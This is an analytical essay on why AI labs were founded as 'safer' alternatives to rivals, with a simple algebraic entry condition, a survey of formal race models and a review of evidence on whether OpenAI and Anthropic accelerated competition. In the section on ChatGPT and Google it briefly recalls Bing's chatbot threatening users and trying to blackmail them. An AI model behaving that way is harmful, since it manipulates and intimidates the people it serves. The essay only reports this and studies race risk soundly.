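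Reflection AI, an American company founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, combines this argument with a national one. When it announced $2 billion of new funding in October 2025, it warned that if frontier AI stayed inside closed labs, a handful of organisations would control the money, computing power and talent needed to build AI, and everyone else would be locked out. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, also described Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's as a wake-up call. He said that if America did nothing, somebody else would build the global standard for intelligence.

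Laskin's two reasons support different policies. If the danger is that a few closed companies will control AI, DeepSeek's free models already help prevent it. They are a problem only if it matters which country an open model comes from. Laskin may be right that it does, since a government might insert hidden biases or cut off later versions. But this is a concern about power, and it gives no reason to think an American lab would be more careful.

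The national argument also works in reverse. The United States and China can each cite the other's labs as a reason to build more of their own, and both can be right about what the other is doing without either becoming safer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that China could not remain a follower for ever and had to contribute ideas of its own. He presented this as a matter of curiosity and national confidence, not as protection against a dangerous American lab, so DeepSeek does not really belong among the labs that use the rival argument. But its success gave Laskin a rival to cite.

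Two large companies used some of the same language when they reorganised their AI work in 2025. In July, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted Meta with others who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. His complaint was about who would benefit and who would be in charge, though he briefly acknowledged new safety concerns. Meta was already spending heavily on AI, so he was justifying the direction of its work rather than the founding of a lab.

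Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team that November. He promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay under human control, and he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He was claiming that Microsoft would be more careful than others, but not that they had forced it to act. This is a more honest position for a company that wants to build the technology anyway, and it lets Microsoft stop without having to explain what a rival might do.

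The table below covers the four labs whose founders presented them as alternatives to someone else's AI. Safe Superintelligence is the doubtful case because its founders only implied the comparison.

| Lab | Rival | Promised difference | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (2023) | Google DeepMind; OpenAI with Microsoft | A "maximally curious" AI, built by a private company free of market incentives | Part of publicly traded SpaceX, which released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 and rents computing power to Anthropic and Google |
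| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | None named; by implication, labs with product cycles | One product, and no short-term commercial pressure | Had raised $3 billion by November 2025, with no quick release planned |
| Mistral (2023) | An emerging oligopoly, mostly American | Open models from a European company | Has sold closed models as well as releasing open ones, including a large open model in December 2025 |
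| Reflection AI (2024) | Closed labs; Chinese open models | Open frontier models built in America | Raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build them |

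## When one more careful lab lowers the risk and when it raises it

The argument's fourth premise is that joining does no more harm than better conduct prevents. Whether this is true depends on how rivals respond, which founders have seldom discussed. A little algebra turns the premise into a condition that a founder could check at least roughly.

### The condition

Suppose one incumbent lab is on course to build AGI alone, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is r. A more careful lab is thinking of entering. If it enters, it has a chance p of building AGI first, and the chance of a catastrophe would then be q, which is lower than r. If the incumbent still wins, the chance is r + d, where d is the risk it adds by hurrying to beat its competitor.

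To find the total risk with the entrant in the field, weight each outcome by its probability:

pq + (1 − p)(r + d)

Without the entrant, the risk is r. Subtracting r gives the change that entry makes:

(1 − p)d − p(r − q)

Entry lowers the risk only if this is negative, which means:

p(r − q) > (1 − p)d

The left side is the benefit of the entrant's greater care, which matters only if the entrant wins, and the right side is the harm from the incumbent's haste, which matters only if the incumbent wins.

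With invented values of 20% for r, 10% for q and 25% for p, the left side is 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − p, or 75%, shows that entry lowers the risk only if d is below about 3.3 points. The table gives the total risk for several values of d.

| Illustrative case | p | q | d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | – | – | – | 20% |
| The incumbent hurries a little | 25% | 10% | 2 points | 19% |
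| The incumbent hurries more | 25% | 10% | 5 points | 21.25% |
| The incumbent becomes more careful | 25% | 10% | −2 points | 16% |
| The entrant will probably lose | 5% | 10% | 2 points | 21.4% |

In the last row, a small entrant with a 5% chance of winning does net harm if it adds more than about half a percentage point to the incumbent's risk. It can improve its chances by moving faster, but that will probably make the incumbent hurry too, and may make the entrant less careful. So q should be the entrant's risk under competition, which may be higher than the risk its founders expected when they planned the lab.

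The entrant's net effect on the incumbent's risk, d, can be negative. If the entrant's haste adds 5 points to that risk but its published safety methods remove 7, then d is −2. Such a lab lowers the total risk even if it has no chance of winning. Anthropic's "race to the top" argument is a claim that d is negative, or at least small.

If another company would have entered anyway, the value of r should already include the haste that company would have caused. This strengthens the case for a founder who merely entered before others, but only if those others really would have entered.

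### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of such a race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), before OpenAI was founded. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

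A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly cuts its safety level, s, gains in proportion to se/μ, because it becomes more likely to win, and e measures how much it cares who wins. It loses in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of teams, because that is its chance of winning anyway and then suffering from the lower safety. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

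With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. More teams and more enmity also raise the risk in most other versions of the model. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that has little need to skimp on safety, and this becomes more likely as the number of teams grows.

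Labs can also raise the risk by learning each other's capabilities. For two bitter rivals with μ at 2, the formulas give no risk if neither knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. When both know both, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so it takes the fewest precautions when a rival is just behind. A lab that stays close to the frontier without leading, as Anthropic first planned, would still put the leader under pressure to take fewer precautions.

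Unlike OpenAI's or Anthropic's founders, none of these teams is more careful by character. When no team knows any team's capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, so q equals r and the entrant adds haste without any benefit. The model shows how large d might be, but it can't show that a lab with better values would do harm, because it assumes that competition overrides such values.

When Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind" philosophy, he was objecting to a rival's success, which is what enmity, e, measures. A founder who fears only that the rival will cause an accident needn't have a high e. So the fear of concentrated power is the motive that makes this race more dangerous.

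The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins. They found that open knowledge of capabilities was then often safer, because teams compete less when they learn they are far apart. When they also let the losers' systems cause harm, the race became more dangerous.

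The condition above ignores the harm that losing labs could cause, which biases it in favour of entry. Suppose both labs finish their systems and either could independently cause a catastrophe. If the risk is 20% for one lab and 10% for the other, the combined risk is 28%, even if neither lab hurries. If Mallaby is right that several labs could stay level for years, this case may be more realistic than a race with a single winner.

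### Whether a careful entrant stays careful

In newer models, labs can differ in how much risk they will accept. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player passes a hidden limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A more careful player can loosen its restrictions to match the boldest player's without adding danger, because the boldest player already determines the overall risk. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player keenest to win.

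This is bad for a careful entrant, because q rises to r. But this result depends on all the systems sharing one hidden limit. If each lab's system could fail in its own way, copying the boldest lab would add to the danger, and a careful lab would have a reason to hold back.

Polborn also found that two is the most dangerous number of developers, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear catastrophe. A lone developer has no rival to beat, and so no reason to take any risk. As more developers join, taking a little more risk is less likely to decide who wins. In an example where the strongest technology has a large advantage, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers and 32% with five. On this model, founding a second lab is therefore worse than founding a fifth.

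Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes another way that believing in one's own caution can backfire. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the chance that it is safe grows with the time spent on safety research. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety, so with the invented risks above it would be a tenth of that harm. The more a player fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium and the sooner the player is willing to deploy, which leaves less time for the research meant to make its system safer. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who reason this way.

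But Tan's players compare deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. That assumes the strongest form of the founders' first premise, that somebody will build it anyway. If the rival might wait, a frightened lab would have a reason to wait too.

### How rivals respond

A new lab might also make its competitors slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader waits for the threshold to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible.

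If this is right, a rival adds the least haste when AI is most dangerous, as long as the firms recognise the danger and can see what each other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react later. Real labs can react, which makes the newer assumption more realistic. But they also keep their best models private for months, and when a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build up a larger lead before the other responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

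Other recent models offer less support for adding another lab. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing", and will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part. Each firm then reasons much as the AI labs' founders did, and all of them would be better off if none raced.

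In the same model, d is negative when one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, because its competitors then have less to fear from it and slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. But rivals have to believe that the careful lab will really go more slowly, and they are unlikely to believe this of a lab that is trying to lead. Anthropic's race to the top depends instead on competition for recruits and reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

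Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies both effects. In this model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts.

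If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same pace would reduce the risk to 6%, so the restrained lab achieves about 27% of the reduction the rule would. But if one lab holds back only slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab would have anyway, and otherwise they speed up.

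The 27% measures the benefit when a lab already in the race holds back. A founder has to compare three labs, one of them restrained, with only two labs. The risk is 57% in the first case and 53% in the second. Gan doesn't make this comparison, and the gap is too small to mean much, because the model rescales each lab's danger when the number of labs changes. Still, these results give no sign that adding a very cautious third lab would make the other two safer.

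In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory game chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A new lab that overtakes a careless incumbent may therefore make the incumbent more careless, though the players in the game had no safety staff, regulators or reputation to restrain them.

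### The unilateralist's curse

A founder has to estimate p, q, r and d, and can easily get them wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why such mistakes matter more when many people could act. Suppose several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want only the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

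Suppose a new lab would do slightly more harm than good, and each possible founder has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that somebody starts the lab is 10% with one possible founder and 65% with ten who judge independently. The founder who goes ahead will probably be the one who most overrates their own care or most underrates the haste they will cause. In the earlier example, if d is 2 points, a founder who believes q is 10% when it is really 18% expects to lower the risk from 20% to 19% but actually raises it to 21%.

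There are many possible founders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But anyone founding a frontier lab needs investors and skilled staff, who could refuse. Their ability to refuse is a weak check on the founder's judgement of safety, since investors mostly judge whether the lab will make money and the recruits are people the founder has already persuaded.

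The curse gets worse when each new founder treats the latest lab as the rival. Suppose every entrant has a q of 10% and a p of 25% and adds 5 points of haste, though its founder expects to add only 2. The first entry raises the total risk from 20% to 21.25%. Because the risk is now higher, the most haste the second founder could add without raising it further goes up from 3.3 points to 3.75. The second founder therefore has a better argument than the first, but entering still raises the risk, to about 22.2%, and a third entry raises it to 22.9%. All three founders are right about their own care, and the second and third can each point to a danger that the previous founder increased.

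Unlike the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model, real founders have commercial and personal motives as well as altruistic ones. They also decide one after another, so a later founder can learn from what happened to an earlier lab. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, which weakens the curse. A founder this cautious would enter only if they would still expect a benefit after allowing for a substantial error in q or d.

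Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others in a similar position disagree. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support such a rule, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded this. Many valuable things began with one person ignoring everyone else. But a founder can give the disagreement some weight without obeying it. Musk heard one dissenting opinion from OpenAI's safety staff in 2018, although they worked for a lab that stood to lose from a new competitor.

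## The charge that each new lab sped up the race

Whether a new lab lowers the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how much it speeds up its rivals, which can't be calculated from a formula. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic think the past ten years show that each lab made the others hurry, and did more harm that way than it prevented by being careful. Some of the episodes they cite are well documented. But nobody can document how the field would have developed without the lab in question, so a critic can take an episode as proof that the lab sped up the race, while a founder can argue that it would have happened anyway.

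### How the charge developed

Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex in December 2015, objected mainly to OpenAI's plan to publish its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader charge on Twitter in 2021. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He added that the net impact of the people involved was their share of that harm "plus a rounding error".

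LessWrong users asked what cooperation he meant. In the discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one commenter argued more specifically that OpenAI had spread the belief that AI research should be available to everyone, so a cautious lab would later face pressure to publish. There were also now, in the commenter's view, two world-leading labs to coordinate instead of one, and OpenAI had attracted money and competitors by making its methods for scaling up language models public. The commenter conceded that more labs would plausibly have appeared anyway and that the methods would presumably have come out eventually.

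Two years later, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) explained why some people objected even to harmless chatbots. Such products "burn timeline", meaning they bring dangerous systems closer and leave less time to learn how to control them. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. The shift is also a change in opinion, and it reflects everything that happened in AI that year, including the work of OpenAI's rivals.

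By 2026 Anthropic faced the same charge. In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for something like a race to build ever more powerful models. That week, in the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) wrote that leaps in AI had "partly sprung from competition". Both are informed summaries by journalists, and neither separates the effect of competition from that of cheaper chips or better ideas.

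Steven Adler remarked that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That is a different criticism, since a lab can be dangerous because it is in the lead, even if it hasn't made anyone else go faster. The more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in November came closer to the charge, since, as Nolan reports, they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky doesn't think good conduct excuses Anthropic. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as calling OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then adding that "None of this makes a difference".

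The most direct version of the charge comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. That November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026) that Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, speeding up China through distillation, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

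Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time it came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to risk falling behind.

He worked there for almost two years, so he is a good witness to that, but he is a weaker one to what happened inside OpenAI and Google. He states all three claims of acceleration in a single sentence, as beliefs. He also credits Anthropic with valuable safety research, important precedents on transparency and some real sacrifices. Someone who gave those more weight could accept nearly every fact in his letter and still think Anthropic had done more good than harm.

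### Researchers and pay

A new lab needs researchers, and in 2015 most of the best ones already had jobs or offers. On launch day, Altman warned Musk about DeepMind's "massive counteroffers," which he had just heard about. He also wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain no such counteroffer, but they confirm OpenAI's response. Brockman wrote the following February that OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000, or 57%, and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

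So the emails show OpenAI reacting to a rumour about DeepMind, but they don't show that DeepMind did its research any faster. OpenAI didn't start the bidding either. Brockman's list shows Apple offering people $550,000 in cash and Google paying one researcher, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 plus $600,000 a year in shares.

Hiring can even slow a rival down by taking its researchers. OpenAI had already hired Sutskever from Google, then the leader, and Brockman was trying to recruit Goodfellow, whom he called the best person at Google Brain. Competition for talent speeds up the whole field only if higher pay attracts more people to AI or researchers achieve more at the new lab than they would have at the old one. Both probably happened over the next decade, as salaries rose and OpenAI bet on large language models earlier than others did, but a pay rise in 2015 is weak evidence for either.

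### Published research

There is firmer evidence that OpenAI's research helped DeepMind. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm for its running and jumping figures, and that DeepMind had explicitly acknowledged this in its technical papers. The algorithm was an older version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method of learning by trial and error that limits how far each round of training can change a system's behaviour.

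DeepMind might have had PPO even if OpenAI had never been founded. PPO's lead author was John Schulman, who had developed its predecessor as a student at Berkeley before OpenAI existed. According to Brockman's salary list, DeepMind had offered "John", evidently Schulman, $250,000 a year. If he had accepted, DeepMind might have had the algorithm first, and perhaps to itself. OpenAI also gained from other labs' openness, because its GPT models are built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

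OpenAI took a bigger step in 2020, when it published papers on its scaling laws and then on GPT-3. These let anyone with enough money estimate what a larger model could do. Alexander noted that at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI produced GPT, and that small start-ups had their own image generators a few months after DALL-E. He concluded that OpenAI had gained no commanding lead and had just "moved everyone forward together".

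The same dates could also mean that OpenAI sped up the field by only a few months. If rivals could catch up that quickly, some of them must have been close already. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know when each rival began its work and why. This is clear for Anthropic, at least, whose founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI and took what they knew with them when they left.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

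Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that, a year earlier, rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. According to three people who were at the company, OpenAI's leaders told staff they had to launch their own within weeks. The staff put a chat interface on an existing model, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Anthropic had a chatbot, the first version of Claude, but was holding it back. If the report is right, Anthropic hurried OpenAI into releasing a product without releasing one itself.

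The report relies on unnamed employees to explain their managers' motives. OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-4, so the rumour may have brought a popular chatbot forward by a few months at most. Someone would very likely have launched one in 2023 even if Anthropic had not existed.

Google's response is easier to follow because much of it was public. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA but had not released it widely. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that Google had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did and was moving more conservatively. The New York Times reported the same month that Google's management had declared a "code red", although Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he hadn't issued one. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot named Bard, and its advertisement contained an error about a space telescope. The next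 day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing that used an OpenAI model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

This is about as strong as evidence of haste gets, because the incumbent already had the technology, gave caution as its reason for waiting, and stopped waiting within ten weeks of a competitor's launch. The competitor even said it wanted this response. In the entry condition, d was clearly above zero for Google in early 2023, at least for product releases.

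It is less clear how much danger this added. Alexander recalled that Bing's chatbot threatened its users and tried to blackmail them, but nobody came to harm. The case that it did serious damage depends on what followed, when Google reorganised its research around competing with OpenAI and investors began to put far more money into AI.

ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on governments. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* called ChatGPT a compelling proof of concept for investing heavily in AI. The commenter also wrote that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. This account is second-hand, and an AI professor has an interest in more state spending on AI. One speech also doesn't show that Beijing changed its plans, since China had already announced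 in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

### Two labs level at the frontier

Anthropic now pushes the frontier forward. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of ability into one index, reported in November 2026 that the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. About a week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude.

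OpenAI cannot have built that model in a week. It was going to reach about the same level in November whatever Anthropic released that month, so removing Fable 5.2 alone would hardly have changed the frontier. Removing Anthropic entirely from 2021 onward is a much bigger change, and the index can't show what effect that would have had. Without an equal to worry about, OpenAI might have trained the same model a year later, or it might have trained it sooner with the money and researchers that went to Anthropic.

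In November 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The same month, OpenAI published figures on its models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. METR calculated from these that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

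The two measures are not comparable, but both labs seem to have accelerated at around the same time. That fits Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic has pushed OpenAI towards recursive self-improvement, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that both labs acquired a very useful research tool. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The company therefore believes, much as its critics do, that information from one frontier lab can speed up the rest.

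Some evidence of pressure comes from inside OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which draws on Reuters interviews, reports that an executive's internal messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth, and that the desire to beat Anthropic had at times caused tension within the company. These reports concern revenue and morale, and people worried about a competitor may work faster without taking less care. But the reports make it difficult to argue that OpenAI would have behaved the same way without Anthropic as a competitor.

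### Copying by distillation

Zarkesh's claim about China concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies made a more detailed accusation, that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

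If the official is right, frontier labs greatly help the projects they say they must stay ahead of. Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI as a reason for Anthropic to continue, but each better version of Claude also gives Chinese developers a better model to copy.

However, the accusation covers American models in general. If Anthropic had never existed, the same companies could have distilled models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic helped them only to the extent that Claude was better to train on than the next best model they could reach, and the gap between the leaders was close to zero in late November 2026. So this is a fairly strong argument that the leading labs together speed up their followers, but a weak one against founding any particular lab. It doesn't apply to a lab without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, because outsiders have no outputs to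 train on.

### Whether safety practices spread too

Labs that copy each other's products may also copy each other's precautions, as Anthropic hoped. The most likely example is the safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards a model needs, given what it can do.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and it committed the company to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and ruled out releasing any model that still rated above medium once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit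 in Seoul, sixteen companies, including xAI and Mistral, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

The order of events and the resemblance between the documents are consistent with Anthropic's rivals having imitated it. But OpenAI had endorsed the basic idea seven months before Anthropic's policy appeared. In the February 2023 statement that Alexander was reviewing, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. Alexander guessed that this referred to ARC Evals, the project that later became METR. That group helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and recommended it to all developers, so it may have influenced both companies. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November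 2023 summit, and it arranged the Seoul commitments with the South Korean government.

Anthropic probably did make it easier for others to act. Once one serious competitor had publicly bound itself, the rest could no longer say that no frontier company would do so, and OpenAI's staff had a finished document to point to. But the public evidence consists mostly of dates, and only testimony or internal documents could establish that OpenAI or Google would not have written a framework without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind plausibly imitated Anthropic, but for most of the companies at Seoul, government pressure is at least as good an explanation.

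The two rivals have shown other signs of restraint. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed voluntary safety commitments and have sometimes run safety evaluations of each other's models. These steps demand less of a company than delaying a model would. Still, the evaluations give each company's researchers a chance to find faults that the other's missed, and a lone developer would have no rival to do this.

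A framework reduces risk only if it changes what a company does, and the company can rewrite it. Judging Anthropic's net effect on its rivals would require comparing the risk that these practices removed with the risk that its models and its competition added. Nobody has measured either, so disagreements about Anthropic are mostly about how large each one is.

### Whether scaling would have happened anyway

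Founders accused of speeding up AI usually answer that it would have advanced just as quickly without them. The growth in computing power can't show this, even though it looks too large to depend on any one lab, because the labs helped to cause it. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and demand from AI companies is a large part of why manufacturers make so many AI chips.

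The evidence from before 2022 is better. Google had the transformer and a chatbot, and Sutskever estimated that in 2017 it had more than a hundred times as many chips as OpenAI. In the *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* discussion, a commenter asked whether GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. The commenter had long thought of AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors.

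All this makes it very likely that somebody would have trained huge language models during the 2020s, but not that they would have done it by 2020, explained to everybody how it worked, and offered the result to the public two years later. Google's conduct before ChatGPT suggests that it would have moved more slowly, at least in public. The defence therefore answers critics who claim that the founders could have prevented AGI, but most critics claim only that the founders brought it forward. If Hassabis is right about the value of another decade or two, losing even a few years is serious.

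A better reply is that going faster early on might make the dangerous period longer or safer. Alexander, who had not asked OpenAI, guessed at three arguments of this kind in his 2023 post:

- Careful developers with a two-year lead should save it for when AI is dangerous, because safety researchers will learn more from two extra years with advanced systems than with chatbots.
- Research now uses up the easy improvements, so later progress will depend on building more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Without that research, someone might discover the improvements late and jump suddenly to superintelligence using computers that already exist.
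- If a weaker AI does something frightening, the world will take notice while there is still time to respond.

The LessWrong commenters made a version of the second argument. One wrote that OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind, so if DeepMind had built GPT-3 first, there might have been less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it.

Alexander was sceptical. He pointed out that no lead had lasted, that the safety researchers he had talked to already had enough work to do on existing systems, and that the plan depended on companies becoming responsible later. Three and a half years on, the argument about saving a lead looks weakest, because the two leading labs are level and neither has much of a lead to save. The argument about computers also looks weak, since METR found that progress sped up in 2026, mostly because AI had started to do research, which the argument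 did not account for.

The argument about a frightening event has held up best. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to the danger surged after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned about human extinction. Whether the warning came early enough depends on how labs and governments respond. Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

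### The founders' early fears

Some critics go further and accuse the labs' leaders of inventing the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers several forms of this accusation, such as that the warnings are advertising for a powerful product or a way to get rivals banned. Its main evidence is that the leaders said the same things before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed superintelligence and what to do about it with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages.

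Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. This evidence that the fear is sincere is about as strong as any could be, at least for Amodei. But it doesn't answer the charge of acceleration, because a sincere founder can speed up a race as much as a cynical one. Zarkesh believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he thinks that confidence in its own good intentions made it easier for Anthropic to justify compromises that kept it ahead.

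The early record slightly strengthens the charge, because it shows that Amodei knew about the danger of a race four years before he started a third competitor. He said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* in July 2017 that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. When Page Hedley, the policy adviser Amodei hired that year, proposed a coalition of AI labs, Brockman kept asking "How do we win?" and how OpenAI would raise more money, Hedley later recalled.

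Amodei can say in his defence that he tried cooperation first and that OpenAI's leaders were not interested. That is a respectable reason for leaving, but others who were just as worried left frontier labs without founding new ones. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, started a nonprofit research group in 2021, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to start a nonprofit that warns about AI. Both have had considerable influence, although neither could train a frontier model or negotiate with OpenAI as a competitor. They are the closest real-life comparison for Anthropic, but an imperfect one, because some of their influence comes from having worked at a frontier lab.

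### The danger of a single leader

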